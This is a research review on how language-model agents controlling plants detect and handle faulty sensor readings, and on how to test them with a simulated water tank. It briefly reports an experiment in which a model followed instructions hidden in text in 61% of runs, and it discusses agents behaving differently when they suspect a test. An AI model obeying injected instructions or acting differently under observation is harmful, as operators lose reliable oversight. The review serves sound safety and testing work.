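x is the reading, x* is the reference and η is the reliability of the reference, from 0 to 1. The strength of the correction, a, rises from 0 to 1 as the gap between x and x* grows from the 95th percentile of normal gaps to the largest normal gap. Suppose the gauge on the 3-metre tank reads 1.60 m, but a scale under the tank implies 2.00 m. If the gap is larger than 99% of normal gaps, a is (0.99 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.8. If η is also 0.8, the reference has a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the corrected level is 0.36 × 1.60 + 0.64 × 2.00 = 1.86 m.

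The tank's two flow meters would be a poor substitute for the scale because the flows determine only how fast the level changes. Calculating the level itself would also require a starting level, and the reference leaves out all level readings, including earlier ones.

Zong and colleagues tested the method on forecasts, not on an agent's decisions. The data came from a steel plant that preheats ladles, a plant that removes water from mine waste, and a simulated penicillin fermentation. Eight forecasting models predicted a temperature or a concentration, with and without the correction. The correction reduced the average error by 30.7% on the original test data and by 80.3% after the researchers added offsets, drift, wrong gains, spikes and missing values. On the original data, the reduction was about 39% for the ladles, 45% for the penicillin and only 9% for the mine waste.

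To find out what the documents contributed, the researchers also built a version that chose its references by correlation alone. These are the average errors of one forecasting model, a Transformer:

| Test data | No correction | Correlation only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, original | 2.57 | 1.76 | 1.18 |
| Penicillin, errors added | 2.94 | 1.27 | 0.66 |
| Mine waste, original | 0.0159 | 0.0150 | 0.0144 |
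| Mine waste, errors added | 0.0100 | 0.0035 | 0.0022 |

Across tests that included a second forecasting model, the full method had 4 to 33% less error than the correlation version on the original data, and 37 to 49% less on data with added errors. Shuffling the descriptions among the variables increased the error in every case, so their content mattered. But the researchers used a variant of their own method as the correlation version and did not test established reconstruction programs.

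The added errors did not include frozen or stale values. The method also depends on accurate documents, so it could choose a bad reference if someone had moved a gauge without updating the drawings. An agent that receives only the corrected level cannot detect that the gauge needs repair, so software should send the original reading too.

### Withholding a result or warning about it

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested SilentGuard, which checks tool results before the model receives them. In the main test, from November 2026, agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The server sometimes ignored or misapplied a condition and returned a plausible count without reporting an error.

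SilentGuard's exact check tests whether the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't equals the total without that condition. Suppose the catalogue has 120 blood samples, 30 of them from 2024. A server that ignores the year returns 120 when asked for blood samples from 2024, and 120 again when asked for those from other years. The sum is 240, not 120, so at least one answer is wrong.

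When a check fails, SilentGuard repeats the call once. If the check fails again, it withholds the number. The agent must then either give a count that has passed a check or answer that it cannot determine the count.

Other checks are learned from earlier good results, for example that a certain field has always been positive. A correct but unusual result can break such a pattern. SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned check as

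1 / (n + 2)

where n is the number of good examples that fitted the pattern. It withholds a result only if this rate is 1% or less, which takes at least 98 examples. No learned check in the tests met that standard, so they all produced warnings. The reasoning is sound, but the measured benefit was small. On another benchmark, agents completed 33.5% of tasks when learned checks produced warnings and 32.1% when they withheld results.

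Withholding made a much larger difference for the exact check. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the server was faulty:

| Response to a failed exact check | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warn | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warn and permit "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
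| Withhold | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

After warnings, the open models' average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 on fault-free tasks, but they usually still reported the count. GPT-5.6 Sol withheld the count in most cases when warned, although its accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. With SilentGuard, its accuracy on those tasks was 100%.

SilentGuard rarely helps an agent find the right answer. Under faults, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% with the guard, because they mostly answered that they could not determine the count. If a quarter of the tasks involved a fault, the models would answer 67% of questions with the guard, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong.

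The check also misses errors that are consistent with one another. On six new types of fault, which Dip and colleagues tested without a model, SilentGuard reduced wrong counts only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Another version, which tried to repair the results, returned 79 correct counts out of 216, compared with SilentGuard's 41. However, it also returned 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

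Sensor readings allow fewer exact checks than databases do. A level of 7.40 m in a 3-metre tank is certainly wrong, but a mismatch between the level and the flows could come from normal meter errors, so checking for one is closer to a learned check. Under SilentGuard's rule, such a mismatch would often justify only a warning, and most of these models ignored warnings.

### Testing the proposed action

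Software can also check the model's answer before it reaches the equipment. The framework from Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University uses a validator for this, and Vyas and colleagues describe two kinds. A symbolic validator uses rules to check that the named equipment exists, that the plant can enter the proposed state and that the chosen pumps and valves suit that state. This takes almost no computation, but it would accept a target temperature that the cooling system cannot reach.

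A simulation-based validator would catch that mistake. It copies the current state of the plant into a digital twin, applies the proposed action to the twin and calculates the result. With either kind of validator, the model receives the reason for a rejection and tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional safety system takes over.

Feedback from a validator can help even weak models. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), this feedback raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on a simple control task from 60.04% to 85.34%. Vyas and Mercangöz later asked models to plan a route from a fault back to normal operation in 180 randomly generated diagrams of plant states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections.

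Results were less consistent in Vyas and colleagues' simulated reactor. With the cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections per run and succeeded every time, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered from a rejected proposal.

The type of validator can matter more than whether there is one. In the OperAItor study, Vyas and Mercangöz compared five arrangements. With Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), the simulated plant stopped in 13 of 20 scenarios without a validator, 7 with fixed rules and 15 with a language model as the judge. The study also tested a simulation-based validator, but this used the same equations as the simulated plant, so the results do not show how it would perform if its model of the plant were inaccurate.

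Some systems, such as *Safe-SDL*, use a filter instead. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict. Digital twins have a similar limit because they can test an action only against faults that engineers have modelled.

### Checking messages against a grid model

GridAnchor checks agents' proposed actions, as well as their messages to one another, against its physical model of the grid. In Bahi and Masrur's simulation, one agent forecasts supply and demand, another estimates voltages, and a third, a tiny language model with 0.83 million parameters, controls batteries and renewable generation.

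If a forecast looks wrong, GridAnchor replaces it with the last accepted value. It replaces a doubtful voltage estimate with its own reconstruction, then prompts the third agent for a new decision. If that decision still looks wrong, GridAnchor makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the predicted voltages within limits, with a safety margin.

Bahi and Masrur compared GridAnchor with other methods over 16 simulated days. The chi-square test in the table triggered the same repair steps as GridAnchor, while the filter checked every action without first looking for errors.

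| Protection | Voltages outside limits | Renewable energy cut back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 30.1 MWh |
| Chi-square test | 0.0002% | 32.2 MWh |
| Filter on every action | 0% | 50.0 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0% | 32.7 MWh |
| Controller that knew the true state | 0% | 30.0 MWh |

The difference between GridAnchor and the chi-square test was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit probably came from the repair steps. Detection still saved energy, because filtering every action curtailed 17.3 MWh more than GridAnchor did. Only three of the 257 errors that the researchers added to forecasts and voltage estimates led to an unsafe action.

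In a separate test, GridAnchor replaced doubtful voltage estimates, as well as forecasts, with the last accepted value. This required a safety margin almost five times as wide, and GridAnchor cut back 1,434 MWh of renewable energy, compared with 158 MWh for a controller that had access to the true state.

### When the check uses the same wrong reading

GridAnchor treats the grid's measurements as correct apart from small random errors and gaps, so it could reject an accurate message if a meter were wrong. A validator that relies on a faulty sensor can also approve a dangerous action.

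Suppose the gauge on the 3-metre tank froze at 1.80 m an hour ago. Since then the inflow has been 120 litres per minute and the outflow 90, so the true level has risen by 60 cm to 2.40 m. The agent wants to store more water and proposes raising the inflow to 150 litres per minute for 20 minutes, which would add another 40 cm. The upper limit is 2.50 m.

| Source of the starting level | Starting level | Predicted level after 20 minutes | Decision |
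|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gauge | 1.80 m | 2.20 m | Approve |
| Last good reading plus the measured flows | 2.40 m | 2.80 m | Reject |

The simulation is equally accurate in both rows, so improving it would not help. A language model used as a judge would probably make the same mistake if its prompt contained only the 1.80. If the gauge read too high instead, the validator would reject useful actions, and its feedback would steer the model towards worse ones.

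A check therefore needs at least one source of evidence that the agent's reading cannot corrupt. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei et al., 2026) addresses a related problem in a water-treatment system that does not use a language model. A digital twin approves changes to the plant's computer network, but an attacker might corrupt the data used to retrain it. The paper adds a separate water-balance check, which calculates flows from the valve and pump commands and compares them with flow-meter readings. The check tolerates differences of up to 0.35 m³ per hour, so in the 3-metre tank, a gauge that drifted by less than about 12 cm an hour would pass.

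*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) takes a more cautious approach and demonstrates it on a drone. The filter considers every state that would be plausible if some of the sensor readings were false, and allows only actions that are safe in all of those states. If one tank gauge read 1.80 m and another 2.40 m, such a filter would reject the extra inflow. The plant would lose production whenever the higher reading was the false one.

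Plants also have safety systems that work independently of an agent and that it cannot override. These systems may still depend on the faulty sensor, as the gauging system's alarms did at Buncefield.

### Conventional detection or a language model

Conventional software has a better record than language models at diagnosing bad readings, as in Klymenko's comparison. It is also fast. GridAnchor takes about 9 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, and Zong and colleagues' correction takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Vyas and colleagues themselves advise against using a language model where existing rules already cover the problem. Existing rules do cover old timestamps and impossible levels.

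A language model's main advantage is that it can use written information that no one has turned into a rule. For example, if a technician's note says that the level gauge stuck twice last week, a fault alarm for that gauge is more likely to be genuine, but a conventional detector cannot read the note.

Zong and colleagues' results are the best evidence that text can improve the handling of doubtful measurements. However, their language model ran before the plant started, when an engineer could check the descriptions. A model that reads notes during operation is also exposed to prompt injection. No published experiment appears to have tested whether maintenance notes help a running agent judge a reading.

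Some systems run conventional checks first and call a language model only when those checks find a problem. In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026), software finds test recordings in which a car's control system broke a safety requirement. A language model then receives a summary of the sensor data from those recordings and names the fault's type and location.

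*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* reports no false alarms outside the attack periods in a run of 1,400 time steps, while a conventional anomaly detector wrongly flagged 273 normal windows. The researchers credit the software around the model, which used rules to limit when the model was called, required a specific answer format and filtered out implausible reports.

This arrangement is weak against errors that the first check misses, such as a slow drift, because the model never examines them. A scheduled review of the day's readings and maintenance notes might catch some of these errors, and a false alarm from a review need not stop the plant.

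### The cost of false alarms

The illustrative accounts in OperAItor imply a loss of roughly $22,000 per plant stop. A check that runs once a minute and wrongly rejects 0.1% of good readings would produce about 1.4 false alarms a day. If each one stopped the plant, the loss would be about $32,000 a day. If there is time, a cheaper first response, such as requesting another reading or sending someone to look, would usually be better.

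*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a safeguard for robots that rejects ordinary commands when the information about the robot's state is stale or the checking software reports an error. A clock or network failure can then leave the robot unable to work, so the design keeps a few emergency actions available, such as stopping, returning to a marked position or asking for help. It also requires that the model's commands never go through unchecked if the checking software crashes.

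Even an emergency action may be safe only for a while. Closing the tank's inlet prevents an overflow, but with an outflow of 90 litres per minute the level falls by 3 cm a minute. If the true level is 1.80 m, the outlet pump will start drawing air after about 43 minutes, so someone has to check the gauge or stop the pump before then.

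## How to test whether an agent distrusts its readings when it should

A test has to reveal both whether the agent acts on wrong readings and whether it rejects correct ones. It should give the agent an ordinary control task rather than ask it about faults.

### Building a test on the tank

Suppose a simulated tank, 3 m high with a floor area of 3 m², holds 1.80 m of water at 14:00. The agent has to raise the level to 2.30 m, hold it there and never let it exceed 2.50 m. Every ten minutes it receives readings of the level, inflow and outflow and sets a new inflow. The inflow starts at 120 litres per minute and the outflow at 90, so the level rises by 1 cm a minute.

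With a working gauge, the agent should stop the rise at 14:50. If the gauge freezes at 14:00, an agent that trusts it keeps filling, and the true level passes 2.50 m at 15:10. The gauge recovers at 15:40, and the run continues for two more hours to show whether the agent starts to trust it again.

The tester pairs this run with a clean one that has the same starting level, changes in outflow and small meter errors. Saad Saoud used this method, called common random numbers, to compare ventilation controllers under identical conditions. A language model adds its own randomness, so the tester should also repeat clean runs to measure how much they differ. Replaying recorded levels would not work, because later levels depend on the inflow the agent chooses.

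The tester should also vary the size of the fault, as Raval and colleagues proposed for their German grid test. The gauge might read 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 cm too low, and the tester would plot the share of runs at each size in which the agent raises an alarm. The result is a dose-response curve, and the clean runs give its value at zero. An agent with good judgement would rarely raise an alarm at 2 cm and would almost always raise one at 80 cm. If the curve stayed at 60% for every size, including zero, the alarms would not depend on the fault.

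Other faults need their own scales, such as centimetres per hour for drift or minutes for a stale reading. The tester also has to record the fault that actually reached the agent, because it can differ from the one intended. Joy's three delay settings all produced the same half-second delay, and a gauge that freezes while the level is constant still gives the correct value.

Some runs should contain real process faults that look like sensor faults, because an agent that blames the sensor for every surprise would do well if tested only on the frozen gauge. If the tank starts leaking 30 litres per minute at 14:00, the level stays at 1.80 m while the meters show 120 and 90, the same readings as with the frozen gauge. A larger test could use two faults from Kim's chemical-plant data, a slow drift in the reaction and a sticking cooling-water valve.

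An agent can't distinguish the leak from the frozen gauge using these three readings, but it can still act well, for example by setting the inflow to 90 and calling someone. If the gauge has frozen, the true level then stays constant. If the tank is leaking, the level falls by 1 cm a minute and takes 130 minutes to reach 0.50 m.

The tester should also vary what the prompt contains:

| Addition to the short record | What it can reveal |
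|---|---|
| Second level gauge | Whether the first gauge has frozen or the tank is leaking |
| Earlier readings | That the level has not changed despite the surplus inflow |
| Measurement time and current time | That a reading is stale |
| Warning that the gauge sometimes sticks | Nothing about this run, but faults are more likely than usual |

Testing every combination of the four additions takes 16 versions of the prompt. A smaller design uses six: the short record, the full record, and the full record with each addition removed in turn. A warning may also make the agent raise more alarms in clean runs, so its benefit depends on the alarm rates in both faulty and clean runs.

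Two simple programs should receive the same readings as the agent. One is a residual detector, a baseline that Raval and colleagues also proposed. The other is a scripted controller that fills the tank until the reading reaches 2.30 m. This script would overfill the tank when the gauge froze, so an agent that also overfilled it would have shown no more distrust than the script. A second copy of the script, which reads the true level, shows the best result this strategy could achieve. The two copies must stay separate, because a script that knows the true state, as Joy's does, cannot show how a simple controller handles bad data.

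### Whether the agent had evidence

A test of whether an agent ignores evidence must ensure that the agent has access to that evidence. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *SSCBench*, a test of software agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders. For each of 120 cases, they first established that an agent could find evidence against the false information before using it. They then determined when that evidence appeared in each run and when the agent first used the affected fact. The test covered five models and 1,191 runs with a fault.

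In one type of fault, the airline's system reported that it had changed a flight but left the booking as it was. An agent could discover this by reading the booking again. In the main analysis, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. Evidence against the report appeared before agents relied on it in 17 of those runs, afterwards in 27 and never in 57. So agents could have disregarded evidence they already had in only 17 of the 101 runs where the error spread.

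GPT-5.6 Luna obtained the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs but still relied on the false report in one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never obtained the evidence and relied on the report in all 30 of its runs. It failed to check the report, but these runs don't show whether it would have ignored the evidence if it had obtained it.

Another fault provides stronger evidence that models overlook contradictions. He et al. changed the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record, and the agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs. The closest equivalent at the tank would be a record in which the level history contradicts the flow readings.

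Small details of the interface also affected the results. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the booking, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. A fair comparison therefore needs the same prompts and tool descriptions for every agent.

In the tank example, a prompt that includes earlier readings contains evidence of the frozen gauge from 14:10, when the level should have risen by 10 cm. An agent that sees only the latest level and flows has no such evidence, because a level of 1.80 m is compatible with any flows. Dorzhiev's false distances were a similar case. Testers can still use runs without this evidence to see whether an agent requests more information, but they should report them separately from runs that included it.

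### Separate measures for separate abilities

One success rate can hide several different failures. For each run, the tester can answer five questions:

| Question | Evidence in the tank test |
|---|---|
| Did the agent notice? | It questions the level reading |
| Did it name the right cause? | It identifies the frozen gauge or the leak, or says "undetermined" when the readings fit both |
| Did it seek more evidence? | It reads another gauge, asks a person or briefly closes the inlet |
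| Did it act safely? | The true level stays between 0.50 m and 2.50 m |
| Did it return to trust? | It uses the gauge again after the fault has ended and several readings agree with the second gauge |

Noticing a problem and acting on it need separate scores. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of systems with several software agents. An agent detected the problem in about a third of the runs, but detection never led to a response that removed the error. In most runs, the evidence was available but no agent used it. AI tools helped label the runs, so the exact shares are less certain than the general pattern.

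When the agent changes its mind also matters. In the flight-change test, the agent had stopped supporting the false report by the end of 26 of the 27 runs in which evidence arrived late. He and colleagues distinguish such a change of mind from preventing the mistake and from repairing its effects. An agent that recognises the frozen gauge at 15:30 has corrected its belief, but by then the tank has been above its limit for 20 minutes.

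To measure the search for evidence, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, simulated an espresso machine with nine possible faults. Each of 12 models started with readings from eight sensors. On every turn it guessed the fault, chose an action such as refilling the water tank, and chose a sensor to read afterwards. The run ended after a correct guess or ten turns. Guessing at random without repeating a guess would take

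(1 + 2 + … + 9) / 9 = 5 turns

on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 1.74 turns and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 needed 2.26. Nemotron 30B, an open model, needed 6.78, which is worse than guessing. Part of the reason seems to be that it lost track of rejected diagnoses, because a prompt that listed them made it faster.

All the sensors worked, and the software told the models when a diagnosis was wrong, which a real plant can't do. A tank version could instead count the checks an agent makes before it acts, and measure how far the water rises in the meantime.

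An agent needs evidence that a faulty gauge has recovered before trusting it again. One plausible reading after 15:40 is not enough, especially if the gauge has stuck several times before. But if the gauge then agrees with a second one for two hours, an agent that still refuses to use it is being too distrustful.

Software can help score these measures, but people need to check its scores. In a test by He and colleagues, a language model received the full record of each run and a description of the fault. It judged 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the false information, and wrongly reported that the agent had done so in 16 of them. In the runs where the agent did rely on false information, the model found the exact step where this began only 49% of the time.

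### Repeating a fault to test a fix

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that tests whether a fix works against the same fault that caused a failure. The agent first runs with working tools while the software records every result. The software then alters one result and runs the agent again, returning the recorded results for repeated calls and sending new calls to the real tools. A third run repeats the fault with a fix in place.

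The researchers tested five agent setups on 12 types of fault, with ten cases of each. The faults included tool failures, such as timeouts and denied access, and bad data, which could be stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The researchers used fixed rules to judge whether the agent had handled each fault properly. Two of the setups used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they had the same totals in each category.

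| Model | Tool failures (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Stale data alone (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 19 | 37 | 5 and 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 4 |

In one stale-data case, a user asked for India's current population. The altered result gave 1.21 billion and the year 2011. Three setups presented this 2011 figure as current. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4.1 mini instead gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

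Llama's score on timeouts rose from 3 to 10 when software repeated failed calls, but its score on stale data went from 4 to 3. Stale results carry no error message, so the software did not repeat those calls. Llama's score on irrelevant answers was 1 in the main test and 3 when the researchers ran the test again without a fix, so small changes in these scores may be due to chance.

The scores include only runs with a fault, so an agent that doubted every result could do well on stale data. The tank test avoids this by also scoring the clean run in each pair.

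### What the mistakes cost

Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain a faulty reading. Agent A flags 18 of these and 24 of the 80 clean runs, while agent B flags 10 and 2. The table gives the total cost, with one false alarm as the unit:

| Agent | Missed faults | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs ten false alarms | Cost if both cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 24 | 2 × 10 + 24 = 44 | 2 + 24 = 26 |
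| B | 10 | 2 | 10 × 10 + 2 = 102 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Never raises an alarm | 20 | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| Always raises an alarm | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Agent A is better than agent B if a miss is more than 2.75 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, agent A is worse than both agent B and an agent that never raises an alarm.

The result also depends on how common faults are. Suppose the agents have the same error rates in a plant where only 1% of runs contain a fault, and a miss still counts as much as ten false alarms. Over 10,000 runs, agent A would miss 10 faults and raise 2,970 false alarms, equivalent to 3,070 false alarms in total. Agent B would miss 50 faults and raise about 248 false alarms, equivalent to about 748. Never raising an alarm would miss all 100 faults, equivalent to 1,000. With this weighting, agent A did best in the test, but in the plant it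 would do worse than both agent B and never raising an alarm.

Combining other outcomes into one score has the same problem. When Saad Saoud changed the weights for air quality, energy and comfort, a different ventilation controller came first. In one case the best choice was not to increase the ventilation.

### Scoring stated probabilities

An agent that states how likely a reading is to be wrong gives the plant more to work with than a yes or no. If its probabilities are accurate, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, users can move the threshold for action when costs or the share of faulty cases change. The Brier score measures the quality of such probabilities:

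B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that the reading in run i is wrong, and yᵢ is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the reading was wrong and 0.81 if it was right.

The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is q and the agent states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

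The last term does not depend on the agent's answer, so the agent does best by stating p = q.

Suppose agent A states a 90% probability of a fault whenever it raises an alarm and 5% otherwise. Its Brier score over the 100 runs is 0.216. A program that ignored the readings and always stated 20%, the share of faulty runs, would get a better score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Agent A does worse because it is overconfident, as only 18 of its 42 alarms were correct. If it stated 43% with each alarm and 3% otherwise, its score would fall to 0.122 even though it flagged the same runs. If a false alarm and a missed fault are equally harmful, the plant should act only when the stated probability is above 50%. It would then ignore these 43% alarms and make 20 errors instead of 26.

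The score needs a baseline because it depends on how common faults are. If 1% of readings were wrong, a program that gave every reading a 1% chance of being wrong would score 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the program can't tell good readings from wrong ones.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score on 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions, none of them about sensors. A program that guessed among the four answers and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer scored 0.105 with 70.5% of answers correct, almost matching Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got 82.7% right. The Brier score therefore combines knowledge with honest confidence, and the tester should report how often the agent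 was right as well.

Asking the agent for a probability during a run could itself warn it that a reading may be wrong. The tester can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation and continuing the original without it. The question should be worded the same way every time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking for a probability for every possible answer improved Brier scores on several datasets but worsened them on a set of hard mathematics problems.

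It also matters when the tester asks the question. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late. At the tank, the tester could ask before the fault, ten minutes and an hour after it starts, and after it ends, and score the answers from each time separately.

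A good Brier score does not guarantee good decisions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states from the confidence its behaviour implies, and warns against substituting one for the other.

The score also gives little weight to cases where one kind of error is much worse than the other. As *Technical Note* (2011) shows, the Brier score equals the expected loss when every value of the cost threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The threshold is below 1/11 when a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, so such cases receive only 9% of the weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that the score concentrates on cases where the two errors are about equally bad. Operators of a plant where an overflow would be a disaster should therefore also calculate the expected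 loss at the plant's own cost ratio. A Brier curve, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes for medical predictions, plots the loss at every cost ratio and shows where poor probabilities do the most harm.

### How many runs

If an agent raises no alarms in n independent runs with a fault, the highest true alarm rate that is still plausible, at one-sided 95% confidence, is

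1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent raises no alarms in 30 runs with a faulty sensor, the 95% upper confidence limit on its detection rate is 9.5%. An agent that detected the fault 9.5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of raising no alarms in those 30 runs. The limit is 45% for 5 runs, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, because the agent sees nearly the same situation each time. Raval and colleagues' 30 explanations came from ten consecutive steps of one attack, with three models explaining each step. If n results come in groups of m and any two in a group have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

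n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. With three groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 30 results are worth about 5.5, and the upper limit rises from 9.5% to about 42%. Because all three models faced the same attack, even this may be too optimistic.

Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs per condition. In the test with instructions hidden in text, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed one type of instruction in all five runs of a small sample. Over 100 runs, it did so 61% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51 to 71%. If the true rate were 61%, the model would follow the instruction in five out of five runs about 8% of the time. The results varied even though the software set the model to choose its most likely answer, because hosted models do not always give the same reply to the same prompt.

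Some of the variation came from the network. In 15 of the 100 runs, no reply arrived within eight seconds, and Dorzhiev counted these as failed attacks. The instruction worked in 72% of the other 85 runs. When a reply is late, the tank's inflow stays at its old setting, so the tester should record timeouts separately and still count any overflow they cause.

Even 100 runs may be too few to compare agents. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, about 80 independent runs per agent are enough to distinguish detection rates of 60% and 80%, but distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 350. Varying the starting level and outflow pattern across 100 runs also reveals more than repeating one prompt 100 times.

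With six versions of the record, six offsets and 100 starts, a test of offsets alone needs 3,600 faulty runs. It needs only 600 clean runs, because all six offsets can share them. A small pilot could show which offsets are so obvious or so slight that the tester would learn little from more runs.

### Recognising a test, and the limits of simulation

An agent that suspects it is being tested may look harder for a trick than it would in a real plant, or take more risks because no real water can spill. Clues such as round numbers, missing maintenance notes and a fault soon after the start can suggest that a tank is simulated. No published experiment appears to have measured how suspecting a test affects an agent's distrust of sensor readings.

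The tester can make the data more realistic by copying the format and noise of a real plant's readings, and by including long stretches without faults and ordinary surprises such as a sudden change in demand. Each run should start without memory of earlier ones, or the agent could learn that faults are unusually common. Afterwards, the tester can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare alarm rates between runs with and without such remarks, although the agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

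A simulation also has to resemble the real equipment. Saad Saoud distinguishes verification, which checks that a program follows its design, from validation, which checks that the design matches the real system. The building simulation passed 11 automated tests but sometimes produced carbon dioxide levels above 8,000 ppm and slightly negative dust levels. The simulation could still show how errors pass through a controller, but not how often they would affect a real building.

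Simulated faults are often more regular than real ones. A real gauge may stick for two minutes, jump, work for a day and stick again. Recordings from failed instruments would provide more realistic fault patterns. Testing the agent on a small water tank with an overflow drain would add real delays and meter errors at little risk. Software could falsify the level reading sent to the agent while a separate gauge, hidden from the agent, measured the true level.

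Plant operators could then run the agent on live data but log its commands instead of carrying them out. This would measure false alarms under real conditions, though sensor faults might be too rare to show how often the agent misses them.
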